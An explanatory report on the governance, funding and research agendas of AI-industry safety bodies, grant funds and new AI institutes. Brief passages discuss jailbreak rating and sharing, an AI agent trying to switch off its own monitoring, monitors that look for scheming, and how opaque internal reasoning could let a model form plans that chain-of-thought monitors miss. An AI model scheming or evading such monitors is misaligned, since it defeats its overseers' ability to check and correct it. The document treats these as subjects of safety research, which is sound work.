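Equal board seats don't give companies and campaign groups equal influence if the Partnership needs broad agreement before it takes a position. When members can't agree, it stays silent and the companies carry on selling the product, which favours a company that wants to keep its business as it is over a campaign group that wants to change it.

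A non-profit member's strongest protest is to leave, since the member contributes credibility rather than money. More than half of the Partnership's members were non-profit, civic or human-rights groups when Access Now left, so one departure barely changed the balance. VentureBeat also listed Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch as members in 2020, but none appears among the partners in the 2025 annual report. They may have left for unrelated reasons. The ACLU and the AI Now Institute, a frequent critic of large technology companies, are still listed.

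### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum focuses on severe risks to public safety, especially the risk that AI could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out major cyberattacks.

Only companies that can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale may join the Frontier Model Forum. They must support outside safety research, have a review process that could delay or suspend a release, and publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks. They must also fund the Forum for at least three years, according to its *Membership*. This gives staff some security, because a company that dislikes a report can't immediately withdraw its money without breaking its commitment.

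Each voting member of the Frontier Model Forum appoints one director. The Forum's first tax return, reproduced by Siviq, a website that publishes non-profits' filings, shows no separate class of members for universities or civil society. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six directors, one from each company. At least four work in policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, also appears as a director on Partnership on AI's 2024 tax return.

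On its tax return, the Forum counted four of its five directors that year as independent, although the board is made up of company representatives. The IRS considers directors independent if they don't draw pay from the organisation or have significant business dealings with it, even if they work for a company that funds it. The number of independent directors on a tax return therefore doesn't show how much influence donors have.

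In Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*, the founders promised an outside advisory board of people with diverse backgrounds and perspectives to help guide strategy and priorities. Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI-backed AI safety forum names first director, plans advisory board* (2023) reported the same promise in October, when Chris Meserole, formerly of the Brookings Institution, became executive director. The annual report published two years later lists the company directors but no advisory board.

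The Forum collected $2 million in membership fees in its first fiscal year, for most of which it had four members. Its revenue was $3 million in fiscal 2025, when it had six. Those totals would fit a flat fee of $500,000 per company, though that is an inference. The sum is trivial for companies of this size. The time of their security and biology experts is more valuable to the Forum, because those experts know things about frontier models that few outsiders can. The companies decide how much of that time to give.

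| | Partnership on AI | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 100 companies, universities and non-profits | Six frontier developers or deployers |
| Board | Equal numbers from companies and non-profits | One director from each company |
| Annual revenue | $9.0 million in 2024 | $3 million in fiscal 2025 |
| Source of money | 53% companies, 47% philanthropies in 2025 | Members' fees |
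| Employees | 28 in 2024 | One in 2023, when the Forum was just starting |
| Choice of topics | Board approves strategy; staff and member groups develop projects | Company-appointed board oversees workstreams of inside and outside experts |
| Publication | Directors may not dictate findings | Experts review drafts; members' views inform revisions |

Five of the Forum's six members also belong to Partnership on AI, and the sixth, Anthropic, isn't on the Partnership's 2025 list. The companies probably wanted a second body because they can't discuss a model's unpatched weakness with more than a hundred organisations. But the Forum's narrow membership means nobody on its board has a duty to speak for people outside the industry.

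### From an issue brief to a technical report

The Forum organises its research into workstreams on biology, cyberattacks, the security of AI systems and frontier AI frameworks. A frontier AI framework is a company's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. The Forum usually publishes a short issue brief on a topic before a longer technical report. It also manages the AI Safety Fund.

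*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, a June 2025 technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, followed several briefs and an expert discussion. In November 2024 the Forum published a brief on what a framework should contain. In February 2025 it published another on thresholds, the points at which a company must run more tests or add safeguards, and discussed frameworks with outside specialists at an event during the AI Action Summit in Paris. It launched its series of technical reports that April. Its biology workstream published a brief on biological thresholds in May, and the report on thresholds in general came out on 18 June, according to the Forum's *Publications* page.

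The biology brief shows what the members contribute. The workstream met "bi-monthly", which could mean twice a month or every two months, and brought together experts from inside and outside the companies. It produced a brief setting out what the Forum called an emerging industry consensus on when a model's biological capabilities should prompt further assessment or stronger safeguards. Even a consensus only among companies can be useful, because it lets a regulator find what all the leading developers already accept in one document. But a threshold that one member considers too expensive may never become part of the consensus, and readers of the brief wouldn't know that anyone had proposed it.

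Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* explains that experts review everything from the cyber workstream before publication, because details of an attack could help criminals. That is a good reason for secrecy, but secrecy makes it harder to tell whether the Forum left something out because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing to a member. The Forum has no public rule comparable to the Partnership's promise that directors won't decide a project's findings.

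More recently, the Forum has allowed for outside criticism. In the second half of 2026 it released a method for rating jailbreaks, which are reproducible techniques for getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Assessors score how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, and how easy it is to use and to discover. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* invites public comments until 21 December 2026 and says the Forum will review them in consultation with its members.

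A common scale for scoring jailbreaks could help companies fix the worst ones first. It will work only if different people give the same jailbreak similar scores and the scores match the real danger. The Forum plans to test both. Outside assessors would make that test more convincing, because a company looks better when a jailbreak of its own model gets a low score. Executives from five members endorsed the method in the announcement, but nobody from Meta did.

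### The AI Alliance

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 with more than 50 other companies, universities and research organisations. Its members wanted to promote open AI, meaning models, software and data that others can download, inspect and modify. Unlike the Forum, it didn't require members to develop frontier models. It gave universities and smaller companies a way to help develop the technology, and gave IBM and Meta allies in arguing against rules that would restrict open models.

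The Alliance grew to well over 100 members within about a year. By 2025 it was organising itself as two non-profits, a charity for research and education and a business league for technology and advocacy. The split makes it clearer which work is meant to serve the public and which serves the members, although many of the same organisations support both. The Alliance is the least useful of the three bodies for studying whether AI companies should hold back a dangerous model, because its members joined to make models more widely available.

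### What competition law allows

Competing companies can break the law just by agreeing with each other. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn agreements to fix prices or restrict output without considering their benefits. They judge most joint research more leniently, weighing its benefits against the harm to competition. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 guarantees this treatment for joint research ventures and protects companies that notify the authorities from triple damages. European Union law also bans agreements that restrict competition but exempts some joint research.

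Two AI companies can usually study a common weakness in their models and publish the results. Telling each other their prices or planned release dates would be much riskier. If OpenAI knew that Google's next model would be six months late, it would have less reason to hurry or to cut its own prices, and customers could lose out even if the companies never signed an agreement.

A joint promise to delay dangerous models is harder to classify. The companies might sincerely want time for safety tests, but they would also be agreeing to keep a product off the market. American courts have been unsympathetic to the argument that competition itself is unsafe. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned competitive bidding by its members, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that the society couldn't defend the ban that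 way.

Competitors can use joint research to hide collusion. In 1969 the US Justice Department settled a case accusing American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies didn't admit wrongdoing. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel.

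A court might be more lenient toward AI companies that delayed a dangerous model, because they would be holding back a harmful product, whereas the carmakers were holding back a technology that made their products less harmful. But a company's lawyers can't promise that, and the penalties for guessing wrong are severe. The same law also protects the public from agreements in which companies settle on a weak safety standard and promise not to exceed it.

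Antitrust law helps explain why both the Partnership and the Forum publish recommendations instead of binding their members to follow them. If each company reads the guidance and decides for itself, there is less of an agreement for a court to object to. But this gives a cautious company no assurance that its rivals will be equally cautious.

### The information-sharing agreement

All of the Forum's members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, after their experts and lawyers worked for a year on its scope and legal protections. The Forum spent $202,278 on legal fees in its first fiscal year, about a fifth of its total spending. Some of that was presumably the ordinary cost of setting up an organisation.

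The agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak or a way to corrupt training data.
- Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate a model, including information about who may be responsible.
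- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping with biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Suppose Anthropic finds a sequence of prompts that gets its model to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. It can pass the sequence to the other members, and each can test its own model and decide what to do. They can do all this without discussing prices, customers or release dates. The companies had already tried something similar. When Anthropic published research on jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, the Forum helped alert researchers at the other companies.

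Sharing information about vulnerabilities and threats carries fairly little legal risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of cyber-threat information were unlikely to break competition law, because the information is technical and usually has little to do with prices or output. Sharing information about capabilities of concern is more delicate, because a company that tells another what its unreleased model can do may also reveal how far ahead it is. The agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, three months before the Forum announced its agreement, so the companies' lawyers had less official advice.

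In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that these exchanges had helped companies make their models safer. The Forum also used the agreement to develop test data and advice on prompts that could have legitimate or harmful uses in biology and cybersecurity. It said its legal and technical systems protected intellectual property and ensured compliance with competition law.

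This is encouraging, since companies could easily have signed the agreement and never used it. But the Forum didn't publish how many reports members exchanged, which companies contributed most or how quickly anyone fixed a problem. None of its concrete examples involves a capability of concern, the kind of information a company would find hardest to give a rival. The Forum could publish yearly totals for each category without revealing how any attack works, which would help outsiders judge whether members share uncomfortable discoveries as well as routine ones.

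The agreement also has a narrow reach. At first only members could take part, which excluded other frontier developers such as xAI, as well as universities and governments. In its February update, the Forum said it planned to test sharing with non-members, beginning with other frontier AI companies. In May, the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage developers to share information. The Forum's members would benefit from legal protection, so governments should check that any new exemption is no wider than necessary. A rule that covers technical warnings about dangerous capabilities, and excludes prices and release plans, would meet most of the need. The companies would still not know whether they could legally agree to delay a model together.

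## How does company money reach independent researchers?

Joint bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum publish their own research, but AI companies also pay for work at universities, small laboratories and non-profits that they don't run. A company can choose the recipients itself or give the money to an intermediary, which selects the recipients and pays the grants.

OpenAI funded outside researchers directly through its Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million programme announced in December 2023 with support from Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Academic laboratories, non-profits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. OpenAI reviewed the applications, chose the recipients and set the research questions, which followed the work of its own Superalignment team on how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. OpenAI disbanded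 that team in May 2024 after both of its leaders resigned, so outside researchers who had built projects around its questions lost their most likely source of follow-up money.

In a pooled fund, several donors pay into one pot, which makes it harder for any single company to set the research questions or end the programme by withdrawing its money. The AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project are both pooled funds, but the companies now have much more control over the AI Safety Fund.

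### What the companies put in

The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with over $10 million. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI funded it together with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and three philanthropic organisations: Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the McGovern Foundation. The Frontier Model Forum publishes only the total, so the companies' share is a guess. OpenAI's non-profit gave $1 million in 2024, just under a tenth of the fund. If the other three companies each gave the same, the four supplied just under 40%. But the companies may have given different amounts, and OpenAI may have given more in other years.

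Even an exact breakdown of funding between companies and philanthropists would understate the industry's role, because some of the philanthropists have financial ties to AI companies. Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, and much of Eric Schmidt's fortune comes from Google.

The Alignment Project is larger and government-run. The UK's AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud-computing arm were among the first backers, alongside public bodies from Britain and Canada, Schmidt Sciences and funds that invest in AI start-ups. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, as did an Australian government institute and several more private funds. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the new money at £12 million and the total at £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6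 million.

OpenAI therefore supplied about 21% of the £27 million total and nearly half of the new money. The institute did not publish the sums from Amazon, Anthropic or Microsoft, so the companies together gave at least 21%. Part of Amazon's contribution is computing power, and it's unclear whether the total includes its value.

### Who writes the questions

The Meridian Institute, an American non-profit, managed the AI Safety Fund until 2025. For the first round of grants, in 2024, it invited researchers instead of holding an open competition. These grants paid for new ways to test what frontier models can do and how dangerous they are, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The Forum gave no figure for invitations or grants when it announced the round in April. That November, the fund published an update on its grantmaking and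 opened its first public calls.

Those calls covered biological risks and cybersecurity, and a third call followed in December on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), its request for proposals on biological risks, offered $350,000 to $600,000 for up to a year's work. The suggested topics included:

- whether a model could help someone to hide the making of a biological weapon, for instance by dealing with outside laboratories on their behalf
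- whether a model knows where laboratories store dangerous viruses and how to get round the controls on them
- how to remove hazardous knowledge from a model so thoroughly that users can't recover it

A thorough answer to any of these questions could show that the funders' products are dangerous, so the companies were not paying only for favorable results. But they also need the research, because a better public test saves each company some work when it reviews a model before release.

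The fund's conditions exclude other research that might be more awkward for the companies. The fund pays only for technical work, so a researcher who wants to study how AI companies lobby, or whether they should slow down, has no call for proposals to answer. It also pays only for research on deployed models. A grantee could discover that a released model gives dangerous help with pathogens, but couldn't use the grant to test the next model before its release, when a bad result would be most useful.

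The AI Safety Fund told applicants that it was independent of its funders and that critical views of them would not disqualify an applicant. This promise is useful, but it applies only to critics whose proposals fit the call.

The AI Security Institute wrote the Alignment Project's agenda, which is broader. The institute's *Our priority research areas* gives two guiding questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. Suppose an AI agent with access to a company's servers tries to switch off its own monitoring. Research on the first question might produce a safeguard that blocks the attempt, while research on the second might produce a training method that prevents the agent from trying.

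The institute arranges the detailed problems by academic discipline, so an economist or a mathematician can go straight to the relevant part. It says some fields have longer entries only because its staff and collaborators have worked on them more. Applicants may propose something that isn't on the list, and the institute accepts non-technical work if it fits the project's priorities.

Companies still have some indirect influence on what applicants propose. The institute suggests looking for ideas in research lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory. The AI Safety Fund's calls recommended papers by Anthropic and OpenAI. Funders have good reason to include these sources, since companies publish much of the leading work, but applicants tend to propose the next step after the papers a funder recommends.

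Seven advisers guide the Alignment Project's direction. Judging by the affiliations the AI Security Institute lists, none of them works for a contributor to the project. Five are professors: Yoshua Bengio, Shafi Goldwasser, Zico Kolter, Andrea Lincoln and Marcelo Mattar. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research. Sydney Levine is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, but the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* doesn't name Google as a contributor.

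The list describes Kolter only as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, but he also chairs the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. The institute should include that role in his entry, even though it would be unfair to treat him as a spokesman for OpenAI's commercial interests when his job on the committee is to restrain the company if necessary.

### How the Alignment Project picks winners

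The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out the path from application to grant. In the 2025 round it had four steps:

1. By 10 September, applicants sent in a short expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem and 500 on the planned results and timetable.
2. The institute checked that applicants were eligible. Its Research Sponsors, who are experts in alignment, then judged whether each project was relevant, feasible, innovative and useful in practice, and whether the team could deliver it.
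3. Applicants on the shortlist spent about four weeks writing a full proposal, with advice from a Research Sponsor.
4. A separate panel assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the final decisions.

Research Sponsors do not sit on the final panel, because someone who has spent weeks improving a proposal may want it to win. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) calls this "advocacy bias".

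The table compares this round with the AI Safety Fund's second round, its first open competition.

| | AI Safety Fund, second round | Alignment Project, first round |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | Over 100 | Over 800 |
| Grants | 11 | 60 |
| Success rate | Under 11% | At most 7.5% |
| Total awarded | Over $5 million | About £27 million |
| Average grant | At least $455,000 | About £450,000 |

The institute shortlisted 101 of the Alignment Project's 800 or more applicants and funded 60 of those. It had planned to send out the first results a week after the deadline, so if it kept to that timetable, its reviewers made this first cut in about seven days, from short summaries. Under the published procedure, the contributing companies have no part in that cut, so they had little chance to keep an unwelcome idea off the shortlist.

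Companies could have more influence at the second stage. Each funder may review and score the full applications by its own criteria, according to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*. Anthropic and Amazon had both joined before applications opened, so either could have done so, but the institute didn't mention whether they had when it announced the winners. A company's low score might not rule out a proposal if another funder was willing to pay for it, but the institute has not explained how it combines the scores.

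OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its gift would not "influence the existing process" and would only let the institute fund more projects that had already passed review. The dates support this, since the institute had published its agenda and closed applications five months before it announced OpenAI's contribution. At the average grant size, OpenAI's £5.6 million pays for about 12 projects, so it probably funded good proposals that would otherwise have just missed out. In a future round, however, OpenAI could be a contributor from the start, with the same right to score proposals as other contributors.

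The clearest potential conflict of interest in the first round involves an adviser, Bengio, rather than a company. One of the 60 grants went to LawZero, a non-profit he founded, for a system called Scientist AI, in which one part proposes explanations and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The institute says it considers conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, and there is no evidence that Bengio had a say in the decision. But the institute announced the winners without naming the panel members or anyone who had stepped aside, so outsiders can't check how it handled this potential conflict.

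The other projects the institute highlighted are far from any company's product plans. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are using the economics of incentives to design rules for AI systems, and studying what happens when a system can deliberately forget what it has learned about a user. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. It's hard to see what a company would gain commercially from picking these projects over others.

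### What changed when Meridian closed

Meridian, which managed the AI Safety Fund, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. Researchers had submitted proposals for the fund's open calls by the end of January, so the change of management came in the middle of the second round. The Frontier Model Forum took over the fund and announced the 11 winners that December. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* called the review rigorous but did not name the reviewers or say whether Meridian had chosen the winners before it closed.

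The companies originally put a neutral organisation between themselves and the researchers. Now their own association, the Forum, holds the money and decides how to spend it. Only the member companies have votes on the Forum's board, so the fund can no longer be called independent of its funders in the sense that it could in 2024. The fund's second round alone paid out more than the Forum's total revenue for fiscal 2025.

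This arrangement has practical advantages. The Forum knows which tests developers lack, and it can show useful results to the people who would apply them. Closing the fund, or spending a year finding someone else to administer a few million dollars, would also have been wasteful.

The list of winners shows no obvious favouritism towards the companies, and several of the projects could produce results that embarrass the Forum's members. Four of the 11 grants went to universities and the rest to non-profits and private firms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. FAR.AI, a safety laboratory, is measuring how far attackers stay ahead of the safeguards in language models. Apollo Research is building monitors that look for scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. The monitors use only the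 system's behaviour, not its internal workings. Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools.

That is reassuring about the second round, but Meridian wrote the calls for it and collected the proposals. The next round will be a better test because the Forum will run all of it.

The Forum plans to spend what is left of the fund on narrowly scoped projects that deal with urgent bottlenecks in AI safety and security. It hasn't explained this choice further, but the size of the fund is probably one reason. The second round used over $5 million of a fund of just over $10 million, and the rest also has to cover the first round and Meridian's costs. At 2024 grant sizes, the remainder would pay for perhaps ten projects at most. That money would achieve little if it were spread over a broad agenda, but it might be enough to get useful answers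 to a few precise questions.

A narrow brief also gives more power to whoever writes it. In an open call, a researcher can propose a problem that the funder hasn't thought of or would prefer to avoid. If the Frontier Model Forum first decides what the bottlenecks are, the fund can support only research on what the companies think is holding up safety research. The Forum could reduce this problem by letting outside researchers nominate the bottlenecks. It had listed no further grants among its latest news by 10 September 2026.

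### The contract

In the Alignment Project, the contract depends on the funder. The British government's science department uses a standard agreement for the projects it pays for, and the other funders may write their own. Two winners of the same competition could therefore have different rights.

Under the government's version, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, researchers report on their progress every month and get paid once they have shown that they've done the work and covered its costs. A university can easily wait for the money, but a small non-profit might struggle, because on a £300,000 grant over six months it would have to find roughly £100,000 to £150,000 of its own before the first payment arrived. The institute may make one payment in advance in exceptional cases.

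Either side can end the agreement without giving a reason, on 30 working days' notice (six weeks) rather than the department's usual three months. That gives little security to a researcher who has just hired someone, although officials, not companies, hold this power over government-funded projects. The department can also stop paying if a grantee takes money from a donor whose activities would reflect badly on the department or the project.

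The grantee owns the results. In return, the government gets a permanent, free licence to use, publish and share them in support of other projects. That makes it harder for anyone to suppress a finding, since the government could publish it. The government could also legally share the material with a contributing company.

The AI Safety Fund asked applicants to read its grant agreement before applying and confirm that they could sign it. Its biosecurity call also asked for permission to show strong applications to other philanthropists, who could fund them if the AI Safety Fund did not.

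Companies that apply to the Alignment Project may be offered an investment instead of a grant. A venture capital fund in the coalition provides the money in exchange for a share of the business. This could help a useful safety tool reach customers, but the investor will want a return, so the start-up has a reason to choose research it can sell and to keep some details to itself.

### Models and computing power

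Researchers need more than money to study the most capable AI, because the companies decide who can use their models and on what terms. The two funds differ in the computing power they offer, and both do little to help researchers get access to models.

The AI Safety Fund's calls for proposals offer cash and don't mention free computing power or special access. The Alignment Project offers cloud computing, much of it from Amazon, and credits for using companies' models over the internet. Researchers can ask for dedicated machines if their work needs extra security. This support is valuable to a university team that could otherwise afford only small experiments.

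Credits give grantees only the same kind of access that paying customers get. Neither fund guarantees that a grantee can inspect the internal workings of a leading company's model or test it before release. OpenAI argues that companies should do the research that depends on frontier models and huge amounts of computing, while independent teams explore theory and unusual ideas. It adds that outside theory could become essential if today's methods stop working.

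This division of work between companies and outside researchers is partly justified, because companies have better equipment for large experiments and the three highlighted projects show how much outsiders can do without it. But it should not be permanent, because only a company's own staff could then check its most important safety claims. Companies could change this at little cost by giving a few grantees early access along with the money they already give.

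### Who sees the results first

Grant managers usually learn about findings before the public does. In the Alignment Project, the grant managers are officials at the institute, who expect a call with the researchers about once a month and review a final report at the end of each project.

How much say contributing companies have over publication depends on the project. In August 2025, the AI Security Institute told applicants that it would decide any limits on publication case by case, depending on who was paying, and that investors might have concerns about commercially sensitive information. It advised researchers to check with their funder before releasing results. Government-funded projects follow the government's standard rules, but the institute hasn't ruled out that researchers funded directly by a company or investor might have to show the funder a draft.

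The AI Safety Fund promised in 2024 to make research results available on its website. In later calls, it favoured open release under licences that let others reuse the work, with exceptions for findings that could cause harm, and told applicants to plan how they would handle a dangerous discovery. The biosecurity and AI agents calls neither give the companies an early look at results nor rule one out. This matters more now that the Forum manages the grants instead of Meridian, because any progress report a grantee sends to the fund's manager goes to the companies' association.

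Developers sometimes have good reason to see results early. If a researcher finds a reliable way to make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon, the developer should hear about it in time to fix the problem before anyone publishes the method. But a company that sees a draft could press for softer wording or prepare a rebuttal. Both funds could give developers a fixed period to fix a dangerous flaw, but no right to comment on anything else.

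### The second round

In February 2026 the British government promised that a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. By 13 August the AI Security Institute considered a similar programme unlikely in 2026, according to a notice on its page *The Alignment Project*, although it expected to offer other grants to academics.

The notice gives no reason. Money is a plausible one, since the institute had awarded all £27 million in the first round and would have needed new contributions for a second. The donors may have declined to give more, or the institute may have preferred a different kind of programme.

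Either way, the change is hard on both unsuccessful applicants and grant winners. The institute had told the more than 700 applicants who missed out in 2025 that they could revise their proposals and try again. It also recommended that projects funded with its own money last only four to six months, so some winners may already have been looking for their next grant when the notice appeared.

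## What do the new institutes study, and who chooses the questions?

An institute with its own staff can decide what to work on, whereas a fund such as the Alignment Project can support only the ideas outsiders send in. In 2026, four new institutes began studying the future of advanced AI. The Anthropic Institute and the DeepMind Institute belong to companies. Researchers founded the other two as non-profits: the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) in August and STABL in November.

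### Who runs the institutes and who pays

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and a former technology journalist, leads the Anthropic Institute. In its launch statement, Anthropic said the Institute would bring together three of the company's existing research teams. The Frontier Red Team looks for the limits of what AI systems can do, Societal Impacts studies how people use them, and Economic Research tracks their effect on jobs. The Institute started with about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*.

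Several of the first recruits came from universities or competitors. Matt Botvinick, formerly a senior research director at Google DeepMind, leads work on AI and the rule of law. Anton Korinek, on leave from the University of Virginia, studies how AI could change the nature of economic activity. Zoë Hitzig, who did similar research at OpenAI, connects the economic work to the training of Anthropic's models.

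The Institute published its research questions in May 2026. Anthropic developed them with staff from across the company and with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can choose some of Anthropic's directors (Anthropic, 2026). The Trust's job is to keep the company working for the long-term benefit of humanity, so at least one group that shaped the agenda has a purpose other than selling AI. Anthropic also expects the Institute's findings to inform the Trust's work.

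Anthropic promised that the Institute would report candidly on what the company learns, but neither the launch statement nor the agenda explains who can block a paper's publication. That omission could soon matter more, because Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market, according to a November 2026 report in The New Indian Express. Once it lists, a finding that its models are destroying jobs faster than expected could move the share price, which would give executives a new reason to care about how the finding is worded and when it is published.

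The DeepMind Institute opened on 16 September 2026. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is its managing editor and leads it with James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) described it as a forum for Google, DeepMind and outside researchers that aims to make academic work accessible to the public.

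Legg's title fits the Institute's work so far, which is more like editing a journal of essays than running a laboratory. The three leaders wrote that contributors "will not always agree". A good test of that claim would be whether the Institute publishes an essay arguing that Google should stop training larger models.

RESI, based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has three founders. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing why it is true. Vinod Vaikuntanathan is also a leading cryptographer. Adam Tauman Kalai left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to start the institute.

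The founders call RESI an independent non-profit. It may well be scientifically independent, but legally it appears to be a fiscally sponsored project. RESI's donation page shows that the Edward Charles Foundation hosts it, so the foundation's board may have the final say over RESI's money, depending on the contract between them. The scientists plan to divide the research among working groups, and each group's leaders will decide how to organise its work. At launch, RESI had not yet settled on the topics or the leaders.

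The same page lists two individual donors, Nick Fitz and Adrien Ecoffet, but not how much they gave. RESI doesn't count as industry-backed on this evidence, because two donors' names don't establish who funds it, and Kalai's former job at OpenAI doesn't mean that OpenAI does.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, his regular co-author, announced STABL in their newsletter. It is unclear who funds STABL, so it would be wrong to call it industry-backed. The founders wrote the research agenda themselves, and it follows closely from views they had already published.

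| | Anthropic Institute | DeepMind Institute | RESI | STABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders or founders | Jack Clark | Shane Legg, with James Manyika and Demis Hassabis | Shafi Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor |
| Legal status | Part of Anthropic | Part of Google DeepMind | Project hosted by the Edward Charles Foundation | Non-profit; exact form not established |
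| Funders | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Two named individuals; main funders not established | Not established |
| Choice of questions | Company staff and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The three leaders, with Legg as managing editor | Founders and working-group leaders | Founders |
| Approval of publications | Not established | Apparently Legg | Not established | Not established |
| First publications | No clear first one, since the merged teams were already publishing | An introduction and four essays | None identified | None identified beyond the founders' earlier work |

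### Reading a model's reasoning

All four institutes want people to stay in control of AI systems that are more capable than today's. In one of the DeepMind Institute's first essays, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who work on safety at Google DeepMind, argue that developers should try hard to keep models' reasoning readable. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, in ordinary language before they answer. Developers already use this as a safeguard, because a person or another AI system can check the reasoning for signs of deception.

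New designs could end people's ability to monitor a model's reasoning by letting the model do much more of it internally. Shah and Dragan measure this with "opaque serial depth", the number of consecutive calculations a model can perform without leaving a readable trace. Cadena 3's *Google DeepMind inaugura un instituto para ampliar el debate sobre la inteligencia* describes their two proposals. Developers or regulators could limit opaque serial depth, or they could require the maker of a less transparent model to show that people can monitor it as well as a more transparent one.

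Suppose a model has 100 layers and must write a word after each pass through them. It can then take at most 100 steps of reasoning before it writes something. If a new design lets the model send its internal results through the same layers 1,000 times before writing, it can take 100,000 unwritten steps, which is enough to form a plan that no monitor would see.

A limit could put developers, Google included, at a disadvantage if the opaque designs turned out to be faster or more capable, so the authors deserve credit for proposing one. The method's weakness is that a model's written reasoning may not match the calculation that produced its answer. A monitor can catch signs of bad intentions in the written reasoning, but finding none doesn't prove that the model has no such intentions.

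### From patching to proof

RESI's founders want stronger assurance than monitoring provides. Designers would state a safety property in advance and then build a system in a way that guarantees it. Testing can't provide that guarantee, because a thousand failed attempts to make a model misbehave don't rule out success on the next one. Singh notes in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that researchers have no comprehensive way to guarantee how advanced AI will behave in unfamiliar situations.

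The model for this approach is cryptography. According to RESI, early encryption schemes were ad hoc, and people kept breaking and patching them. For example, if a cipher always turns the same message into the same code, an eavesdropper who learns what the code means will recognise it the next time it is sent. The designer can fix that leak, but fixing the known leaks doesn't show that there are no others.

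Goldwasser and Silvio Micali changed this in *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984) by defining security as a game. The attacker picks two messages. The sender secretly encrypts one of them, and the attacker has to guess which. Blind guessing works half the time. A scheme is secure if every attacker with a realistic amount of computing time satisfies

$$\left|\Pr[\text{correct guess}] - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| \le \varepsilon(n),$$

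where n is the length of the key and ε(n) shrinks so quickly as the key grows that it soon makes no practical difference. The definition puts no restriction on how the attacker works, so it covers methods that nobody has invented yet.

They also built a scheme that meets the definition. A toy version uses 77, which is 7 × 11. The receiver publishes 77 and 6 but keeps 7 and 11 secret. To send a 0, the sender squares a random number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 77. To send a 1, the sender also multiplies the square by 6 before taking the remainder. If the random number is 5, a 0 becomes 25 and a 1 becomes 73.

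The receiver divides the result by 7. Squares leave a remainder of 1, 2 or 4 if the random number wasn't a multiple of 7, so 25, which leaves 4, stands for a 0, and 73, which leaves 3, stands for a 1. The sender picks a new random number each time, so the same message rarely looks the same twice. Anyone can factor 77, but real keys use primes that are hundreds of digits long.

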